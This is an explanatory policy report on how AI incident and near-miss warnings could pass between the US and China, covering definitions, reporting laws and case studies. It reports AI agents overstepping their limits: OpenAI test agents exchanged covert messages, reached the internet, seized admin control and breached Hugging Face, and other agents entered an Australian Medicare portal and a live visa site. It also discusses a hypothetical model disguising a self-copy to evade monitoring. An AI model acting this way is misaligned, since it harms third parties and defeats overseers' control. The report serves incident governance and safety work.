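# Sharing AI incident and near-miss information between rival geopolitical blocs

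## What is an AI incident, and what would it take for a warning to reach a rival bloc?

Sharing AI incident information between rival blocs means that one country tells a competitor about AI failures, misuse and dangerous behaviour that occurred within its borders and that the competitor's developers may soon face. The United States and China matter most here because they lead in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

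*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a typical failure in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A Chinese firm that sells a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own, would want to know about this because its agent may have the same permissions over customers' files and may misread the same kind of instruction. To find out, its engineers would need to know what the user had asked for, what the system could access and why no safeguard stopped it, almost none of which would appear in a headline.

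In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Neither government defined "incident" in the sentences that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from their announcements.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise (an outsider breaking into it or tampering with it) or unexpected behaviour causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard held, as when a coding agent issues a damaging delete command and a permission check blocks it. A hazard is the underlying source of danger, such as the agent's unrestricted right to delete files, and it can be present in a product for months before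 anything happens.

Some warnings come before any such event. A dangerous-behaviour finding is a test result showing that a model can or will do something harmful. Wei and Heim cite tests in which models proved capable of blackmail and deception. A misuse discovery is a developer's finding that someone is using its model for harmful purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven reports of this kind that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, on topics including phishing, malware and influence campaigns.

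Specialists do not use the terms "incident" and "hazard" consistently. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents and reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China, classifies near misses as hazards. So even two people from the same bloc who speak the same language can misunderstand each other.

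The OECD's definitions are broad. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
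- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard uses the same list of harms, but the event need only be one that "could plausibly lead" to them. Psychological harm, financial loss and damage to a reputation all count. Training a model on copyrighted material can count even before anyone has released the model. Perset and Aranda also define two categories more severe than the ordinary incident. A serious incident involves death or comparably grave damage, and a disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

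The breadth is meant to help governments and organisations learn from harms elsewhere in the world, which is the aim of *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The paper proposes a common report form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a much narrower definition, designed for a US–China channel. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes slow-onset problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse. The paper also proposes leaving attribution, the judgment of who caused an incident and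 whether it was deliberate, to other forums.

The deletion of the company's code is an incident under the OECD's definition because the company lost property. It is not one under the IAPS definition, because a single firm's loss is not a large-scale emergency, so no American official would notify Beijing and the Chinese firm would not hear about it. If the same agent, with the same fault, began deleting code at thousands of companies in one afternoon, that would easily meet the IAPS definition. The IAPS threshold depends on the size of the consequences, but the engineer on the other side mostly cares about the cause, which is the same in both cases.

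| Event | OECD definitions | IAPS definition |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes one company's code | AI incident | Outside it |
| A permission check blocks the agent's delete command | AI hazard, as a near miss | Outside it |
| A test shows that a model will resort to blackmail | AI hazard, if harm could plausibly follow | Outside it |
| A developer finds criminals using its model for phishing | AI hazard; AI incident once a victim suffers harm | Inside it only at very large scale |
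| Thieves steal a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) and copies spread worldwide | AI hazard; AI incident once harm follows | Inside it |

The broad approach also has a drawback, as the OECD's own monitor shows. The monitor uses language models to sort news stories covering about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says in one place that this produces around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it produces 30. One item the software classed as an AI hazard, in May 2026, was the news that Washington and Beijing were considering formal talks on AI (OECD, *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises*, 2026). A duty officer who received 30 such items a day would soon stop reading them. The narrow definition makes sense for alerts urgent enough to wake someone, and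 the broad one for a library that engineers consult when they have time.

### Notification, information sharing and joint response

A notification is a message sent promptly to say that a specific incident is happening or has happened. Information sharing is the routine exchange of lessons, methods and data outside an emergency. In a joint response, both sides act together to contain the damage. In the case of the runaway coding agent, the notification might be three lines naming the product and the command that triggers the failure. Information sharing would mean sending an analysis of the cause some weeks later. In a joint response, engineers in both countries would coordinate to shut the agent down.

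People often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that this leads to badly designed systems. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among many parties that depends on trust. In its scheme, incident reporting begins with a defined event and runs one way, from a company to an authority, usually because the law requires it. The affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead incident response in real time. Elmgren and Koh borrow this scheme but write "notification" where the Forum writes "reporting", because no regulator has authority over two sovereign governments and any message between them would be voluntary. Their proposal covers only notification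 and information sharing, and contains no enforceable commitments.

Vulnerability disclosure, a practice in software security, is closely related to incident sharing. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, so that the maker can fix it, and later tells the public. A flaw can be disclosed even if it has never led to an incident.

### Blocs and tracks

A bloc is a group of states that share technology and security information and restrict rivals' access to it. Companies often divide along the same lines. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information on exploitable flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The companies in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American or American-owned. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements from the first year but names no cases. No Chinese developer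 takes part, so all six companies can learn a lesson without it leaving the bloc.

Diplomats sort contact between rival blocs into tracks. Track I means official talks between governments, such as the US–China AI Dialogue that the two countries set up in September 2026 (the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue). Track II means unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. In spring 2026, for instance, three Americans travelled to China to discuss loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) stress in *Ahead of Beijing* that they went as researchers and policy practitioners. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the experts but speak in a private capacity, so they can suggest an idea, or take one back to their governments, without committing anybody.

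Unofficial talks are a reasonable way to agree on terms, but they are too slow to be a good way to send urgent warnings. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue for years, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest, explicitly not to trust. CISS, Tsinghua's centre for security studies, says its dialogue project has produced three reports on AI terminology. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, also lists shared definitions first among four proposed tasks for an official dialogue, followed by routine information sharing, notification procedures and reviews after an incident.

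### The chain a warning must pass

A warning that takes the official route has five links to get through, and it can be lost at any of them.

1. Someone notices the event. A user may take the failure for an ordinary glitch, or may have nowhere to report it.
2. The developer recognises what the event means. Engineers may fix the fault as a routine bug and never ask whether other companies' models share it.
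3. The home government learns of it. A company that fears a penalty or bad publicity may keep silent wherever the law lets it.
4. The home government tells the rival government. Officials may lack a clear sender, a working line or any wish to give away what they know.
5. The rival's developers act on it. The message may stop at a ministry, or arrive with too little technical detail for an engineer to use.

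If each of the five links worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of warnings would arrive (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is hypothetical, but because losses compound across the links, repairing only one, such as the line between capitals, may change little.

Warnings may stall early because people tend to complain to whoever is nearest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. With AI, the nearest company may be one that built its product on another company's model. Even a developer that knows about a danger may not share it. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) ask whether a laboratory that found a dangerous new capability would tell the world, tell the government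 in confidence, or patch the problem before release and say nothing. They propose a voluntary American reporting hub because they saw no adequate official system for collecting this information.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American government bodies involved in frontier AI, none clearly responsible for evaluating models or for risk diplomacy, and describes a parallel problem in Beijing. The older hotlines between the two capitals are also poorly suited to AI warnings. Elmgren and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 air collision near Hainan. The people on those lines lack the expertise to judge an AI failure.

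Developers can act on a usable warning once it arrives. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) says that a company that learns of new risks elsewhere can revise its safety levels, preparedness plans or policy on scaling up capabilities. Some warnings also bypass both governments, because a developer that publishes its findings reaches the rival's engineers directly.

### Why near misses matter most and travel least

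People who are harmed complain, sue and talk to reporters. A breach can also become news, as one did in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). A near miss, by contrast, may be recorded only in a company's internal log, so nobody outside the company knows to ask about it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many near misses also fall below the threshold for formal reporting. Public databases do not fill this gap, because the OECD's monitor draws on news stories, and Croxton and colleagues think that collections of media reports hold only a small fraction of all incidents.

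Yet most of the lessons come from near misses, largely because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody has shown that AI systems fail in these proportions, and "incidents that caused no harm" is a broader category than near misses. But the reasoning still applies to AI. The blocked delete command and the successful one can have the same cause, and an engineer can also learn from the blocked one which safeguard worked, without any customer being harmed.

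Aviation shows that people will report such events under the right conditions. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA rather than by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA's staff remove identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. American railroads then copied the model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of some 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, given how hard they compete. The railroads were also all under one government and had no reason to think a report about a close call would reach a foreign rival.

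## How did news of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach travel, and whom did it reach?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Both companies are American, so the first warnings did not have to cross a border. The case is still worth studying because the companies have published unusually detailed accounts of who knew what and when. Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI understood there was something to warn about.

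### Early signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI's 26 August technical report traces the trouble to May, when agents meant to work separately began leaving messages for one another during training. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the internet access at about that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. A week later an internal system crashed under the agents' traffic, and on 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had internet access again the next day.

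OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some warning signs should have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise that the agents had been exchanging messages or why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it almost six weeks earlier. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The information failed to pass between two teams in the same company, long before anyone could have considered telling a foreign government.

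JFrog, the maker of the crashed software, was the one outsider to hear something early. On 6 July OpenAI told it about a security flaw that the agents had exploited. Software companies routinely disclose vulnerabilities, but they have no comparable practice for reporting that their own agents have started cooperating without permission. In this case, the people who could have sent such a warning did not yet understand what the agents were doing.

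### From the intrusion to OpenAI's statement

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday 11 July, and the intrusion lasted until Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected it "earlier this week", which most naturally means Monday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal account that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests that it detected the attack on Saturday. Both could be right if an automated signal came at the weekend and a person acted on it on Monday. Hugging Face's fixes hint at this, since they include alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

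By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and it had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible or who was running it. The FBI heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed its own part in it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An American official who wanted to warn Beijing that day could have described the attack but not its source. The warning might even have sounded slightly accusatory, because Hugging Face had raised the possibility that the model was an unrestricted open-weight one, and some of those are Chinese. This is a good argument for Elmgren and Koh's proposal to keep attribution out of such messages.

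OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their own research systems, which they did not connect to the breach. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies identified the culprit by sharing what they had found.

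In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named its models as the source of the breach and described its findings as preliminary. The Cloud Security Alliance published more detail on 27 July in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added a seven-point update, according to Fortune (2026).

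On 26 August OpenAI released its 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis of the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. This excluded the weeks in which OpenAI missed the early signs and the week in which it failed to recognise its own models' work, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of those periods.

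### Why the press counts the delay differently

News readers could conclude that OpenAI took five days, a week or ten days to admit its role. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives five days, and Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* gives a week. By the companies' own dates, all three figures are roughly right, but they measure different things.

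| Delay | Counted from | Counted to | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI's public statement, 21 July | The Record |
| About 7 days | End of the intrusion, 13 July | OpenAI links it to its own models, 20 July | Fox Business, iTnews |
| About 10 days | Start of the intrusion, 11 July | OpenAI's confirmation, 20 July in private and 21 July in public | Tom's Hardware |
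| About 8 weeks | An OpenAI team sees early signs, late May | OpenAI's public statement, 21 July | Calculated from OpenAI's dates |

Reports also differ on the start date. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the hacking from 9 July, roughly when the agents were getting onto the internet and two days before they ran anything on Hugging Face's machines.

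Accounts also differ on when the companies first spoke. Four people, among them Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters it was 20 July, according to Fox Business. OpenAI gives 17 July, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under 16 July. The most likely explanation is that Wolf and the others did not count an enquiry OpenAI sent as a customer. OpenAI's date of 17 July is probably the best one, because OpenAI sent the enquiry, and 20 July is when the two companies first discussed the attack as a shared problem.

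The last row of the table matters most for a rival developer. A Chinese laboratory running similar tests in June could have used the news that agents were escaping their restrictions without knowing anything about Hugging Face.

### The Chinese model that helped with the defence

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried frontier models that American companies offer over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says AI helped it do in hours what would usually take days.

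A Chinese product helped an American company to understand an attack by another American company's models. Hugging Face describes no contact with Z.ai or with any Chinese official, so this is not evidence of cooperation between rivals. It needed no contact, because companies can use an open-weight model without its maker's approval or knowledge. Hugging Face counted it as a benefit that none of the attack data left its own systems, which also meant that Z.ai learned nothing from the work itself. The model had come to the United States from Beijing some time before the attack, but no information about the attack went back until Hugging Face published its post.

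The filters stopped the American models before anyone could compare them with GLM-5.2, so the episode does not show that GLM-5.2 was better at the job. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before an emergency. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work, so the next investigation may not need a Chinese model. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI credits Hugging Face with using "their own open-source models" and does not mention Z.ai or China in that passage.

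### How other governments found out

Thailand's national computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, published a bulletin on 21 July as part of its job of passing such news to a local audience. *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) relays what Hugging Face had announced in a public post five days earlier.

The breach soon entered an existing legislative debate in Washington. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident. The draft was dated 13 July, before the public knew of the attack. The bill's reporting duty would not apply to events inside structured testing, where this one began.

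No evidence has emerged that anyone sent Beijing a direct official notice. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, JFrog, other affected services, outside lawyers and security consultants, but no foreign government. Washington and Beijing did not agree to set up their incident channel until September. Even if the channel had existed, the breach probably would not have met the narrow IAPS definition of an incident, because the two companies contained the damage themselves. OpenAI also could not have supplied the most important fact before 20 July.

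Chinese developers therefore had the same public statements and press coverage as everyone else. On 16 July they could learn that an AI system had carried out the attack, and on 21 July that it had come from a safety test at a leading laboratory. On 28 July OpenAI publicly identified the exploited software, which gave its other users a reason to check their installations. An account of why the models had behaved this way and what signs OpenAI had missed followed on 26 August. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If that is right, Chinese laboratories are among those that most need the August account, which reached them about three months after the first signs.

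### Anthropic's disclosures and the Australian Medicare case

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It disclosed three such occasions, PBS reports, and in October 2026 it reported unintended actions by its models on real websites. Such disclosures depend on the developer finding the event in its own records and deciding to report it. Hugging Face had the technical skill to catch the intruder itself, but a less alert victim may know nothing until the developer notifies it.

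In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The service was one of four Australian government systems that an OpenAI model reached that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and OpenAI's own account. The files held aggregated statistics, and the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

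The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the Medicare breach to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, dates it to the early morning of 19 June. Both dates refer to the same hours, because it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach, and its security team had documented it by 12 August.

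Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told anyone in Canberra. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 84 days after the date Albanese gave, it emailed five paragraphs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address the public can use to report security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the flaw nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

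OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a complete account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That wish is understandable, but a short message in August would have let the agency close the hole a month earlier. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. OpenAI also had better contacts than a public inbox. Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the matter.

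A slow internal review, a preference for complete reports and a badly chosen address were enough to cause this. Rivalry and secrecy between blocs cannot explain it, because Australia is a close American ally. An American company whose agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server would face the same obstacles, and would also have to worry that Chinese officials might read its email as a confession to espionage.

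Once public, the news passed easily between blocs. Albanese revealed the breach in New York on the evening of 23 September, and Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) appeared the next day. By contrast, the news had taken nine days to get from an inbox at Services Australia to the prime minister's office. Xinhua's report covers Marles's complaints, the type of data and the planned investigation, but not the flaw or what the agent had been trying to do. A Chinese engineer who read it would have learned that such incidents happen, but very little about how to prevent them.

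## Who must be told at home when an AI system fails?

A government can warn a rival only about the failures it knows of, and it usually depends on the developer to report them. Few countries require developers to do so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report serious incidents. In 78 other cases, it looked for such a provision and confirmed there was none. Australia waited four weeks for OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. The study counts 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, only two of which concern serious incidents.

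California, the European Union and China have binding rules that cover at least some AI failures. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House has demanded that developers report incidents but has not set a penalty for failing to do so.

### California and New York

California's law applies to frontier developers, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

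- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

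A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human supervision.

Only the deception clause can cover an event that has harmed nobody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that whether a developer has to report such an event depends on a clause like this. The Hugging Face breach shows how much the law leaves out. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but there is no sign that they injured anyone or caused anywhere near a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if its agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the clause describes, and whether they did is debatable.

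The report can be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the model was in internal use, but need not give the cause. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a fine of up to $1 million for failing to report, while a smaller frontier developer has the same duty but faces no fine. The large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries might reveal a near miss.

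California exempts the incident reports from public records requests. Legislators may receive versions with trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. Foreign governments are not on that list, so a warning to China would have to go through the federal government.

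New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must include the same four items as reports in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

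New York also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the act had its own list, which, according to National Law Review, included the "escape of model weights" and the critical failure of technical controls. The change gave developers a single definition for both states but dropped the wording that most plainly covered a model getting out of a laboratory.

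### Washington's demand for disclosure

President Trump signed two documents on AI security in June 2026, and neither created a general duty to report incidents. The executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a policy with reporting requirements, but only for AI in the government's own national security systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

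The tone changed in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that. The State Department processed none of the applications.

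The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement specified no means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force was working to a 120-day deadline. Even without a specified means of enforcement, a developer would be unwise to ignore the disclosure demand. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had already made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

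*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives more useful detail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it with two other federal agencies, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. It describes ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, the ninth of which is to notify the government.

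The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. This excludes cases where an agent follows a hacker's orders. Hoefer stresses that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and that the agencies also want to hear about near misses. These criteria are much closer to what engineers elsewhere would want to know than California's list of deaths and injuries, but no company has to follow them.

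The arrangement looks a little like the voluntary reporting hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed in 2024, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. They wanted NIST to run it partly because NIST does not enforce rules. They also suggested earlier or fuller access to the data as a reward for companies that reported.

Companies have good reason to want some reward for reporting, or at least protection. A candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In November the White House task force recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cybersecurity incidents voluntarily and in good faith (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026), but this would not stop private lawsuits.

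### The European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. As enacted in 2024, the article allows 15 days in general, 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with fines for companies that fail to comply. The Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already occurred, so near misses do not count.

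Under a different part of the Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns this into deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code's examples include a model that copies out its own weights. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes the Code as the practical form of the Act's rules on systemic risk.

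The EU also has the clearest legal route for passing a report abroad. The Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement, which Beijing would first need to conclude.

### China

China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, have by far the shortest deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a significant incident to their sector's regulator and the police. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. The measures cover software faults as well as attacks, so they can apply to an AI failure, but only if it damages networks, systems or data beyond set thresholds.

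*AI incident reporting*, a review written when the measures were still a draft, concluded that harm from frontier models would fall under the same framework as other cyber incidents. It suggested that the CAC wanted to merge scattered reporting duties and prepare for more advanced AI.

China's AI-specific rules mainly govern content. According to the Future of Life Institute, providers of generative AI services must promptly stop illegal output or misuse, correct the problem and inform the authorities, and deepfake services have a similar duty. Providers would clearly have to report a chatbot that produced banned political material, but probably not a model that misled its own engineers about a test.

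China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh treat this as a sign that preparing for AI emergencies is becoming a priority in Beijing. That matters for the fourth link in the chain, because officials who have planned for an AI emergency are more likely to see the value of a communication line to Washington. But the listing does not specify which failures developers should report, or how soon.

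| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses and laboratory events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the Office of Emergency Services | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Laboratory events count; near misses only under the deception clause |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers tell an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | 72 hours | As in California |
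| US federal demand and voluntary practices | Developers tell federal agencies | Incidents involving their models, including control incidents | "Immediately", with no number of hours | Both count, under the voluntary practices |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems tell national authorities | Serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | Near misses do not count |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed tell the AI Office | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | A model copying out its weights can count |
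| China, cybersecurity measures | Network operators tell the CAC, or a sector regulator and the police | Damage to networks or data above a threshold | 1 or 4 hours | Only if the damage passes the threshold |

### A model that copies itself during a test

Suppose a frontier model copies itself to an unapproved server during an internal test of its programming skills. Engineers notice and shut the copy down within an hour, and nobody is harmed.

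In California, whether a developer must report that a model has transferred itself out of the company's systems depends on how the model did it and whether engineers were testing for it. The developer has nothing to report if the model used a permission that engineers had carelessly left open. It must report within 15 days if the model disguised the transfer to get past monitoring and the developer accepts that this behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. But if engineers had set up the test to see whether the model would try to get out, the developer doesn't have to report even a disguised transfer. The developer makes all these judgments about its own product. From January, developers covered by New York's law will have 72 hours to make the same judgments.

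Article 73 does not apply, because no high-risk system has caused harm. A company that signed the Code of Practice probably has five days to report. It might object that a copy on another of its own machines is hardly a breach, or that the EU's rules do not yet cover a model it has not released.

If nobody told the model to copy itself, the event fits the federal definition of a control incident quite well. The agencies would like a report, and the White House says it must be told immediately. If a safeguard had blocked the copy, the agencies would probably still want a near-miss report.

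If the same model were in a laboratory in Beijing, an unwanted copy that lasted an hour on one server would be unlikely to reach the damage thresholds in the cybersecurity measures. It would also involve no illegal content, so the company could probably fix the problem without telling anyone.

### What developers tell one another

A developer with no duty to report an incident to its government may still warn its competitors. The self-copying model would probably fall under the agreement that six American companies signed through the Frontier Model Forum, since the agreement covers dangerous capabilities. It probably wouldn't cover a coding agent that deleted one customer's files, because the companies limited it to risks to national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies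 were using the agreement.

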